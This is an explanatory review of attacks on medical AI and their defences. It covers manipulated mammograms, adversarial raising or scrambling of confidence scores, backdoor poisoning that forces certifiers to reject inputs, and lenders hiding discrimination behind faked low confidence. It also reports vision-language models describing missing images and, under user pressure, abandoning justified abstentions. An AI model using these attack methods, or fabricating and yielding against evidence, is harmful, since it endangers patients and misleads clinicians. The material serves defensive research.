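*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doctors could detect manipulated mammograms. Software had removed cancerous tissue from images of patients with cancer, or inserted it into images of patients without, rather than making faint, meaningless changes. Of 363 images that an AI model had originally read correctly, it misread 251 (69.1%) after manipulation. It missed the cancer in 42 of the 44 images from which the software had removed cancerous tissue.

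Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images was real. Half of them were manipulated. Afterwards, the specialists studied 100 pairs of real and manipulated images and repeated the test with new ones:

| Years of experience | Manipulated images spotted, before and after training | Real images recognised, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
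| 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Before training, the specialists spotted between 29% and 71% of the manipulated images, and the most experienced specialist spotted the fewest. Training clearly helped only the specialist with 12 years of experience. The specialist with 13 years also spotted more manipulated images afterwards, but rejected about half of the real ones, so the training seems to have made this reader more suspicious but no better at telling real images from manipulated ones.

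Radiologists would probably spot fewer manipulated images in practice, because they would not be looking for them and almost every image would be real. But they would also have the patient's earlier scans and notes, which could reveal that a tumour had suddenly vanished. A digital signature would also expose these images if they were manipulated after signing.

Joel and colleagues cite a study in which software was much better than human experts at spotting faint adversarial alterations in chest X-rays and eye photographs. But a radiologist can prevent harm without seeing the alteration. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the image still shows the patient's true condition, so a radiologist who reads it will find that the AI's answer doesn't match. This works only if someone reads the image and trusts their own judgement over the AI's, so it would not protect patients screened by an autonomous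 device such as IDx-DR.

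## Attacks on the confidence score, and rejection with guarantees

Withholding low-confidence answers gives little protection against an attacker who can raise the confidence score, even if the model is well calibrated. Calibration is an average over cases from some source, such as a hospital's ordinary patients, but an attacker chooses individual cases. Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, so about ten are wrong. An attacker who finds one of those ten cases can submit it a hundred times and get a hundred wrong answers at 99% confidence. Conformal guarantees also fail, because cases chosen by an attacker are not exchangeable with the reference cases.

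An attacker can aim for a confident wrong answer. They can also leave every answer unchanged but scramble the confidence scores, or lower the scores until the system rejects nearly everything.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar images

In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors that reject images the model classifies with low confidence. The models sorted small images into ten everyday classes. The team altered images of other things so that the model would confidently assign them to a chosen class.

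One detector, ODIN, uses temperature scaling and a slight adjustment to each image to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The other is called a "confidence-calibrated classifier", but it isn't calibrated in the usual sense. Its developers trained it to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when an image is unfamiliar. Both had cut-offs that flagged 5% of familiar images. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector missed when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels:

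| Source of the images | ODIN | Confidence-calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 photographs | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 98.7% | 45.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Before the attack, the second detector missed 16.5% of the ImageNet photographs and 11.7% of the VOC12 photographs. The attack made it miss three to four times as many.

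The 47.5% probably understates the danger. Sehwag and colleagues also tried the attack with no limit on the changes, and the detector still caught many of the images. But an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a genuine picture of the chosen class, which the detector would nearly always accept, so the attack must have missed changes that would have worked. The team suspects the attack got too little information from the model about which changes would help.

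Training a model to resist attacks that alter familiar images did not protect it when attacks altered unfamiliar ones. With changes of up to eight grey levels, attackers made such a model predict the class they chose 22.9% of the time when they started from familiar pictures and 87.9% of the time when they started from random noise. A plausibility gate would block random noise, but an attacker could start from a genuine scan of an unfamiliar disease instead.

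To counter these attacks, the team added a "none of these" class and trained the model to put altered unfamiliar images in it. Training with 5,000 images from one collection made attacks that started from that collection succeed much less often, and gave some protection against attacks that started from other collections. Later defences instead train models to give altered images low confidence, or calculate limits on how far an alteration can raise that confidence.

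### Spoiled scores with unchanged answers

Raising the confidence of an answer that is already wrong takes a smaller change than creating a new error. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly finds a tumour with 60% confidence, and the system rejects anything below 90%. A dishonest clinic that wants the claim approved only has to raise the score to 90%.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) tested an attack that lowers a model's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones without changing any answer. One target was a model with 77.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each pixel by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little over one grey level. After the attack, nearly all of the model's 20% most confident answers were wrong, but its accuracy was still 77.7%, so a hospital that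 monitored only accuracy would not detect such an attack.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, which trains a network and its rejection rule together. One version answered 77.8% of a set of small pictures, and the attack raised its selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all the pictures, and 8.29% of 77.8% is 6.45%, so the rule accepted nearly all of the network's errors, up from about one in twelve before the attack.

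These figures compare the system at the same coverage before and after the attack. A hospital with a fixed threshold would probably also see coverage fall, because most answers are right and the attack lowers the confidence of right answers. An attacker could avoid that warning sign by altering only the images that the model gets wrong. The attacker would need to know which images those are, but Galil and El-Yaniv point out that they could make a good guess using another accurate model.

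Ensembles resisted attack better than single networks, but still poorly. When the attacker had no access to the model's internals, the average selective risk across all levels of coverage rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a single network and from 6.4% to 27.9% for an ensemble of five. Standard adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly, gave little protection.

### Forcing a system to reject

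If an AI system normally answers 800 of a hospital's 1,000 daily scans, the hospital needs enough radiologists to read the other 200 unaided. An attacker who makes the system reject every scan leaves those radiologists with five times as many to read.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that certifiers, a safeguard against adversarial inputs, can make availability attacks possible. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no alteration of the input up to a given size could have changed the model's answer. If it finds no proof, the system rejects the case.

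The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular mark on the input, during training. The model behaves normally in testing because the test images don't carry the mark. When the attacker adds the mark to an input, the certifier can no longer prove that the model's answer is safe. Poisoning 1% of the training data cut the share of certified answers by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against backdoors had little or no effect. The proofs remain valid, so the attack stops the service without causing it to certify an unsafe answer.

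Learned deferral adds another target, the rule that decides who gets each case. A specialist paid per case could profit from an attack that sends them more. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) simulated three experts, one much weaker than the others, on everyday pictures. An attack that misdirected cases cut the whole system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, and one that sent them to the weakest expert cut it to 13.4%.

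The team then trained a more robust rule, which kept accuracy at 49.8% and 64.8% against the same two attacks but scored only 67.0% on unaltered pictures, 5.8 points below the ordinary rule. A hospital using the robust rule would have to accept this lower everyday accuracy even if it was never attacked.

### When the operator is the attacker

The organisation that runs a model can misuse rejection too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender trains its model to report low confidence for them and sends them to a slow review that many will abandon. A health insurer could do the same to patients with expensive conditions.

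The team showed that this is easy to hide from an accuracy check. In one test, a model predicted whether people would repay a loan, and the attack targeted applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. Retraining lowered the model's confidence in its predictions for this group to around 60%, but its accuracy there was 93.7%, almost the same as before. Accuracy over all applicants also barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%.

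The mismatch between 60% confidence and 93.7% accuracy is a calibration error that an auditor can look for. The proposed audit runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes, sorts the answers into confidence ranges, and checks that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a limit in each range. This is stricter than checking the average gap, which rose only from 0.9% to 2.9% in the loan test.

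The company may not want to show the auditor its model, and the auditor can't trust the company to report the scores honestly. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company first commits to one model, then proves that that model produced the scores and that the gaps are below the limit, without revealing anything else about the model.

The audit works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people. Suppose the model has a genuine confidence of 60% on 100 reference cases and gets 60 of them right. If the auditor's sample also includes 50 targeted people with the same stated confidence, and the model is right for 47 of them, accuracy in that range is 71%, which is 11 points above the stated confidence. With only five targeted people, the gap is less than 2 points, which could easily pass the audit. A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often miscalibrated by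 accident.

The cryptography is also slow for images. The loan model took 0.42 seconds per record, but the estimate for a typical image model is 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of data per image. Checking 1,000 scans would therefore take almost four days on the team's laptop. None of the tests used medical data.

### Training for low confidence on altered images

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer with high confidence on altered images, but it often fails when the changes are slightly larger than those in training. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead teaches the model to become less confident as the alteration grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject the altered image.

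During training, software alters half the images in each batch to give a wrong class as much confidence as possible. If *δ* is the alteration, *ε* is the largest one allowed and there are *K* classes, the training target for the correct class is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

and each other class gets (1 − *λ*)/*K*. The constant *ρ* controls how fast confidence falls. With two diagnoses and *ρ* = 10, the target is 100% for an unaltered image, 67% for a change a tenth of the maximum size, and almost exactly 50% for a change half that size.

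The idea is that rating all classes equally likely is a sensible answer for any strange image, so the model can extend it to changes it has never seen. The paper reports better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger changes, changes confined to a few pixels and visible frames around the picture. The model also kept more of its accuracy on unaltered images. The team set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images that the model classified correctly, and tested the model with attacks designed to maximise confidence in wrong answers.

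This is good evidence, but it does not guarantee that a stronger attack would fail, and the images were not medical. The method may also make mass rejection easier, because it is designed to turn small adversarial changes into low confidence. That is worthwhile if a doctor reads the rejected scans promptly, but it would not help a clinic with no doctor to read them.

### Guarantees for small changes

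A certifier can provide a guarantee by calculating the highest confidence that any alteration up to a given size could produce. Consider a model with two classes whose raw score is 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, the raw score can move by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. An unfamiliar input with a raw score of 0.2 gets 55% confidence, and no alteration of that size can raise it above 67%. A system that rejects inputs with less than 90% confidence is therefore certain to reject this one, even after such an alteration.

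For a deep network, the certifier calculates upper and lower limits on the output of each layer in turn. Exact limits take too long to calculate for large networks, so practical certifiers use looser ones and may fail to certify an input that is safe. Developers can train a network to keep the limits tight, but this restricts what it can learn. The guarantee also covers only images close to the unfamiliar ones that the developer checked, so an attacker can start from a different unfamiliar image.

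Conformal prediction can also allow for small changes made by an attacker. In the earlier biopsy example, a 30% probability of cancer gave a p-value of 10%, so with a permitted error rate of 15% the system reported "benign". Suppose an attacker could have lowered the probability by up to ten points. The genuine probability could then be as high as 40%, and if 39 of the 199 reference cancers scored 40% or lower, the p-value is 40/200, or 20%. Because this is above 15%, cancer stays in the set alongside benign, and the biopsy goes to a pathologist.

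If the software always assumes the worst case in this way, the set omits the true diagnosis no more often than the permitted error rate, even after an attack of that size. The cases must still have been exchangeable before the attacker altered them. More sets will contain several diagnoses, so coverage falls for every patient, attacked or not. The method also needs a proven limit on how far the attack can move the probability. This limit can come from a certifier or from averaging the model's output over many noisy copies of the image, which makes the output less sensitive to any small change.

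### Diverse ensembles for electrocardiograms

A single alteration can fool every network in an ensemble. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) tried to make the networks disagree when someone has altered a heart recording. It penalised networks for relying on similar features and gave each network a different band of frequencies from the signal. The extra training took about ten minutes per network, on top of almost six hours.

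The table gives results for single-channel recordings with four possible labels. An outcome is good if the ensemble marks a right answer as certain or a wrong answer as uncertain. The figure for good outcomes is an average over all thresholds.

| | Ordinary ensemble | Diverse ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| Genuine recordings | 83.8% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
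| Weakest attack | 66.8% | 59.0% | 78.6% |
| Strongest attack | 0.8% | 0.6% | 9.6% |
| **Good outcomes** | | | |
| Genuine recordings | 81.7% | 81.1% | 78.0% |
| Weakest attack | 66.4% | 63.5% | 74.7% |
| Strongest attack | 15.2% | 68.0% | 33.6% |

Under the strongest attack, the diverse ensemble was wrong on almost every recording, but it was much better at marking those answers as uncertain, which is what a system with rejection needs. Against the weakest attack, it did slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble on both measures, and adversarial training did better. But on a second set of recordings, with 12 channels and nine labels, adversarial training cut accuracy on genuine recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the diverse ensemble lost no accuracy.

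A plausibility gate might catch some attacks on heart recordings, because standard attacks leave square-edged steps that a heart can't produce. Wiedeman and Wang therefore also tested smoothed alterations that look physiologically plausible. The diverse ensemble did about as well against these, with 65.7% good outcomes at the strongest setting. Both attacks targeted all the networks at once, but they were adapted from methods for changing a model's answer, so an attacker who also tried to make the networks agree might do better.

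### A bound for arbitrary inputs

All the guarantees so far apply only to input changes of limited size. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves one that holds for any test inputs, provided the system can reject inputs and sees the whole batch before deciding which to answer.

Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier that makes the same predictions on all the training cases but different predictions on many of the new ones. It rejects the cases where the two differ, and repeats the search until it can find no such classifier.

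Suppose the training data contains only healthy patients with a lactate of 2 or less and ill patients with a lactate of 4 or more. The classifier puts the cut-off at 3, but the true cut-off is 2.5. An attacker submits many cases with a lactate of 2.9, which the classifier labels healthy. Another classifier with a cut-off of 2.5 fits the training data equally well and labels them ill, so the system rejects these cases.

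Errors are limited because the true rule always agrees with the training data. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted cases, the true rule would be a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also seldom rejects ordinary new cases, because they come from the same source as the training cases, which it never rejects.

The theorem assumes *n* training cases, a test batch of the same size, and a set of possible rules with VC dimension *d*. This measures how flexible the rules are, as the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, wrong answers make up at most a share *ε*\* of the test batch, and so do rejections of cases that the attacker left alone, where

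$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

This holds even if the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and the algorithm. The system may reject every case that the attacker changed, but the attacker can't use those cases to make it reject many others.

The bound is discouraging for medicine. A rule that adds up 40 weighted measurements and compares the total with a cut-off has a VC dimension of 41. With 100,000 training cases and *δ* = 5%, *ε*\* is 12%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 21 million training cases and a test batch just as large. Deep networks are far more flexible, so the bound would usually guarantee nothing for them. The team also proved that, for some sets of rules, no method can do much better.

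The other assumptions are demanding too:

- **The true rule must be in the set.** If even the best available rule is wrong on a share *η* of cases, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections much below the order of √*η*. With labels that are wrong 1% of the time, that is on the order of 10%, and experts disagree about many diagnoses far more often.
- **The rule must not change.** New patients can differ in any way, but the same findings must still lead to the same diagnosis.
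- **The system must see the batch first.** A sepsis model that scores patients every hour can't wait for thousands of others. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a later check could still be useful, for example by finding a cluster of unusual lung scans at the start of an epidemic.

The bound also applies to the share of errors in a batch, so it offers little protection against someone who needs only one error. In a batch of 100,000 claims, a limit of 1% would allow 1,000 wrong answers, and a dishonest clinic's altered scan could be among them. The team's experiments used handwritten letters. A version of the algorithm trained on lower-case letters was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or letters the simulated attacker had chosen.

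## Vision-language models given missing or mismatched images

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can give a confident answer about the wrong image even when no one is attacking it. If a scan fails to upload, or the software attaches another patient's scan, the model still has the question and often the patient's history, which may be enough to suggest a diagnosis. Header and quality checks should catch most black images and images of the wrong body part before the model runs, but they could easily miss a sharp chest X-ray of the wrong patient.

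### Why a model can answer without looking

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that researchers often use in tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from missing medical images, most of its answers named a disease. Heart attack and melanoma were among the most common.

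Vision-language models can still answer correctly without an image. On six sets of test questions, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the team removed the images. Guessing can inflate this measure considerably. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. The average also hides large differences. On 2,000 expert-level medical questions, Gemini-3-Pro scored 38% without images and 78% with them. But guessing can't explain why a small text-only model, which the team trained on questions and answers about chest X-rays, beat radiologists by an average of more than 10% on new questions from the same collection.

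The questions must therefore contain clues to their answers. Some come from the way people write tests, but ordinary medical requests contain them too. If a request describes a heavy smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, and asks whether there is a mass, a model that says yes without using the image has a fair chance of being right.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training, which rewards a model for giving the correct answer a high probability. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, the most that a model can gain by using the image is

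$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is the information the image adds. Suppose the answer to a question is yes for 90% of patients, and the image always shows which answer is correct. The question alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. A model that ignores the image and always says yes with 90% confidence is only 0.47 bits short of a perfect score. It is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check on ordinary cases would not reveal that it ignores the image.

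Ordinary training data also contains no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image that usually goes with the question. Image collections contain many noteworthy findings, which would explain the model's bias towards disease.

Some models do use the image, but not reliably. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One vision-language model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes every time. A text-only model got 55.3% right, outscoring two of the five vision-language models. On a subset where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, although always answering yes would have scored 100%. Three of the vision-language models clearly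 used the X-ray, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the researchers replaced it with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) reports that replacing the image with a similar one lowered the accuracy of four small models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, but by 48–61 points on general ones. Part of this difference may arise because two similar scans often have the same right answer.

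### Asking the model to check the image

A hospital could ask the model to check that an image is suitable before reading it. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *MedObvious*, tested this ability with 1,880 tasks, each showing a grid of four or nine medical images. In most grids, one image doesn't belong, for example because it is flipped or shows the wrong anatomy. In 37.5% of the tasks, nothing is wrong. The best of 17 models scored 63.2% overall, compared with 88.4% for a human expert. The table gives the share of tasks that each got right:

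| | One image doesn't belong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (best overall) | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |

(The overall scores also average over question formats, which is why the expert's is below both figures in the table.)

Most of the models tended to report a fault whether or not there was one. A gate that made mistakes on good studies as often as the best model did on faultless grids would stop 39% of the good studies. Accuracy also depended on the answer format. MedGemma found the odd image in 86.1% of tasks when it answered freely and 23.6% when it chose from a list.

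The test used small open models and older or smaller commercial ones, so the strongest current models might do much better. Comparing nine images is also harder than checking one. But for a simple check of the body part, a specialised classifier like the one described earlier, which was right on 98.5% of images from a new hospital, looks safer.

Some models refuse images that are grossly wrong. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test, models were asked whether a finding was present. Gemma-4-26B declined every question when it had no image, and 1,599 of 1,852 when it had a photograph of a cat. With the cat photograph, every answer from the other two models that used the X-rays was "no". In a patient's record, that answer would look like a normal result, even though it is correct that a cat photograph shows no pneumonia.

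### Confidence when the image is wrong

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, measured what happens to confidence when the image is missing or wrong. They put yes-or-no questions from three medical benchmarks to seven small open models and changed only the image:

| Image | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 76.2% | 87.1% | 48.7% |
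| None | 54.4% | 79.0% | 49.6% |
| Black square | 54.0% | 79.4% | 30.4% |
| Another patient's | 56.0% | 90.1% | 29.4% |

Accuracy fell almost to the level of a coin toss, but the models' average confidence fell by only eight points when the image was missing and rose when it was replaced with another patient's. A gate that relies on the model's confidence is therefore badly suited to catching mix-ups, and raising its threshold would probably not help.

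Better calibration would not solve this either. Suppose the question is whether a patient has fluid around the lung, and the software attaches a clear X-ray of another patient who has none. A perfect model would confidently answer no, which would be right about the X-ray but possibly wrong about the patient. The lower share of "yes" answers with other patients' images suggests this happened in some of the tests. Preventing such errors requires checking whose scan it is.

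A confidence threshold may favour answers that depend less on the relevant part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the area of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For Qwen3-VL-32B, average confidence was 82% on correct answers that changed when the area was hidden and 94% on those that did not. Some of the unchanged answers may rest on real evidence elsewhere in the X-ray.

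*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that when researchers removed the correct option from a question, accuracy fell but uncertainty did not rise to match. However, uncertainty on the original question helped predict which answers would fail after the change.

Giving a model an "I don't know" option is not a dependable solution. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave MedGemma this option on radiology images, eye photographs and skin lesions. They started with cases that it answered correctly and confidently, then added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. When the share of confident correct answers had dropped to the score achieved by always giving the most common answer, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 16–100% of cases, depending on the type of image and damage. Some of these diagnoses were correct. Another model, Ovis,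 made the opposite mistake and chose "I don't know" for every undamaged eye photograph.

Hao and Floresca predicted from MedGemma's internal activations whether it would answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 90–99%. This predicts the model's choice, but a gate has to assess whether that choice is right.

### Refusals that give way under pressure

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed leading commercial model on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors. They replaced each image with a white rectangle and gave the model the option to abstain. It abstained on six questions in one run and four in another. Its responses to 35 questions described the image as blank or unusable, but it still answered 29 of those questions.

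This is more defensible than it sounds, because the model could answer 38 of the 60 questions correctly from the text alone. A doctor who reads the whole response would see the warning, but software that extracts only the final answer would discard it.

The team then put pressure on the model for ten turns. In one run, the user kept asking whether it was sure. In the other, the user claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer. The model eventually answered every question on which it had first abstained. In one case, it first stated that the image was white and showed no heart tracing. After the user asked whether it was sure, it described an irregular heart rhythm. Two turns later it wrote that the image did look empty, then chose another answer.

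Pressuring the model can't reveal whether its answer is based on the image. The first claim about the specialists changed 98.1% of answers given without the image and 94.4% of those given with it. Simple doubt changed 51.8% and 62.5%, respectively. Among questions the model originally answered correctly, 99 of 100 changes ended in a wrong answer. This is largely because a correct answer can only change for the worse, but it still shows that checking the model by challenging it can do harm. A safer design would keep the refusal outside the conversation, so that only a new image could reopen the case.

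### Describing first and testing without the image

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered the skin lesion in 200 photographs and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. It abstained in 12% of cases and otherwise usually diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the team told it to describe the visible features before deciding, it abstained in 72%.

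That is a big improvement for a change of wording, and the instruction also made diagnoses of visible lesions more accurate. But the model still diagnosed more than a quarter of the covered lesions. The 72% comes only from covered lesions, so it doesn't show how often the instruction would make the model refuse to diagnose a visible one.

Another approach is to test whether the model's answer depends on the image. Wu and colleagues compare the model's support for its answer on the real image with its support when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. If the support barely changes, their method treats the answer as risky. The method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 73.6%, compared with 61.6% for the model's own estimate that it was right and at most 57.5% for methods based on agreement between repeated answers. With selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) limited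 to 10%, the model could answer 49.6% of questions using this method, compared with 31.2% using its own estimate.

The method needs four extra runs for every question. Because it was trained to combine the results of those runs using labelled answers to the same benchmarks, it may do worse on a hospital's own questions. *EVADE* (2026) describes an alternative that needs no training. The model answers once from the whole image and once from a close-up that it selects, and the system abstains if the two answers conflict.

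### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image doesn't fit the question. They paired each training question separately with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Across ten open models, the share of unsuitable images for which a model answered as if the image were valid fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%.

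The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered as if the image were valid** | | |
| Black image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| **Refused needlessly** | | |
| Correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training helps least with scans from the wrong patient, where hospitals need it most. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans belong to the wrong patient. At these rates, training would prevent about 13 answers about the wrong patient but raise needless refusals from about 260 to 1,470, or roughly 90 extra refusals for each answer prevented. The model does much better on black images, but a simple check of pixel values would catch those without refusing any good scans.

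Needless refusals also varied a lot between training runs, reaching 44.3% in one run of another model, InternVL3-8B. A developer can adjust the balance between needless refusals and answers to unsuitable images after training. In one Qwen run, this cut needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised answers to unsuitable images from 6.0% to 10.3%.

After Qwen was trained only on correct images, the share of unsuitable images it answered rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. A hospital that adapts a model to its own scans could therefore make it more likely to answer when a scan is missing. Adding black images to the training data fixed only the response to black images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about genuine images still left the overall rate at 77.3%.

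A separate gate can stop unsuitable images as well as the trained model does. In one comparison, a program that scored how well the image matched the question let the model answer questions about 6.0% of unsuitable images, the same rate as after training. The gate caused slightly fewer needless refusals (25.8% against 29.2%), but the trained model gave more right answers when the image was correct (45.4% against 38.4%). The original model got 55.2% of those questions right. Instructing the model to abstain when the image didn't fit cut answers about unsuitable images to 7.0%, with 38.0% needless refusals.

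A model can be trained to use the image more without losing accuracy. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* describes a training method that penalises a model for giving the same answer when a similar image replaces the right one. Accuracy rose by 6.7 percentage points, and the rate of visual hallucinations fell by 8.0 points.

Larger models seem to need less correction. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model answered despite an unsuitable image 45.0% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model. Training cut the larger model's rate to 10.1%. But size alone has not removed the problem, as the strongest models named in any of these studies, including GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, also answered without images. Newer models have since replaced them.

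### Answer, ask or abstain

A refusal is more useful if staff can tell from it what to do next. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a system that asks for a better input when the input is damaged and abstains when the input is fine but the answer is uncertain. Staff could then retake a blurred eye photograph while the patient is still there, or send an ambiguous scan straight to a doctor.

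One paper tested four medical models on chest X-rays, CT scans and eye photographs. The inputs included damaged images, garbled text and images that did not match the text. Entropy was only weakly related to whether answers were correct. A small added network that uses the model's internal activations did better, raising the AUROC by up to 6–8 percentage points. It needed fewer than 500 labelled examples to adapt and no changes to the model.

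That gain is in predicting which answers are reliable, not in choosing correctly between asking for another image and abstaining. If a cataract makes every photograph of an eye cloudy, for example, asking for another one only delays the referral, so the system would need a limit on repeat requests.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking for missing information from passing the case to a clinician, but for text-only models. A test that counts both as abstention can't detect when a model asks for more information but should pass the case to a clinician.

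## Language models given invented facts or injected instructions

A false statement in a patient's notes can look exactly like a true one. A potassium of 74 is physiologically impossible, but a false note that "cardiology advised stopping the blood thinner" uses real terms and reads like sentences doctors write every day. Only someone who knows what the cardiologist advised could tell that it is false.

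A gate for text can still look up drugs and tests in a standard vocabulary, apply range checks to any numbers, and compare the notes with the rest of the record. These checks would catch an invented drug name or a misplaced decimal point. They would miss most false sentences made entirely of real terms, so a lot depends on whether the language model reading the notes rejects those sentences.

### Invented tests and signs

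In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 300 patient descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". A model failed if it elaborated on the invented item instead of questioning it.

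Without a warning, the six models failed in 50–82% of cases. Adding a warning to the prompt cut the average failure rate from 66% to 44%, and that of GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' output made no significant difference. Every description contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show how often the warning would lead a model to treat a real but rare test as invented.

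Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024, so these percentages no longer describe the best systems. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested models from 2025 on 4,695 more elaborate cases. In some, software had rewritten a medical conversation to include bad advice. For example, the assistant blames chest pain and sweating on stress, and the user then asks how best to rest. In others, the model read a real case report and answered a question with a false premise, such as what a tumour's "CRHI", a nonexistent index, would be.

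Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate, 29.1%, and Qwen3-235B the highest, 59.0%. These rates are the share of marking criteria that the answers failed, not the share of answers that contained a falsehood. One of the three criteria for the "CRHI" question is that the answer discuss kidney function, so a model that correctly rejected the index but did not discuss kidney function would have a "hallucination rate" of 33% on that question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest failure rate on case reports, also wrote the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers, including its own. Newer models have since replaced all the tested models.

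### False advice in discharge notes

Omar and colleagues' next study used real hospital discharge notes. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The team also used health myths from social media and short cases written by physicians. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports more than 3.4 million runs across 20 models, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, mentions nine models and more than a million prompts.

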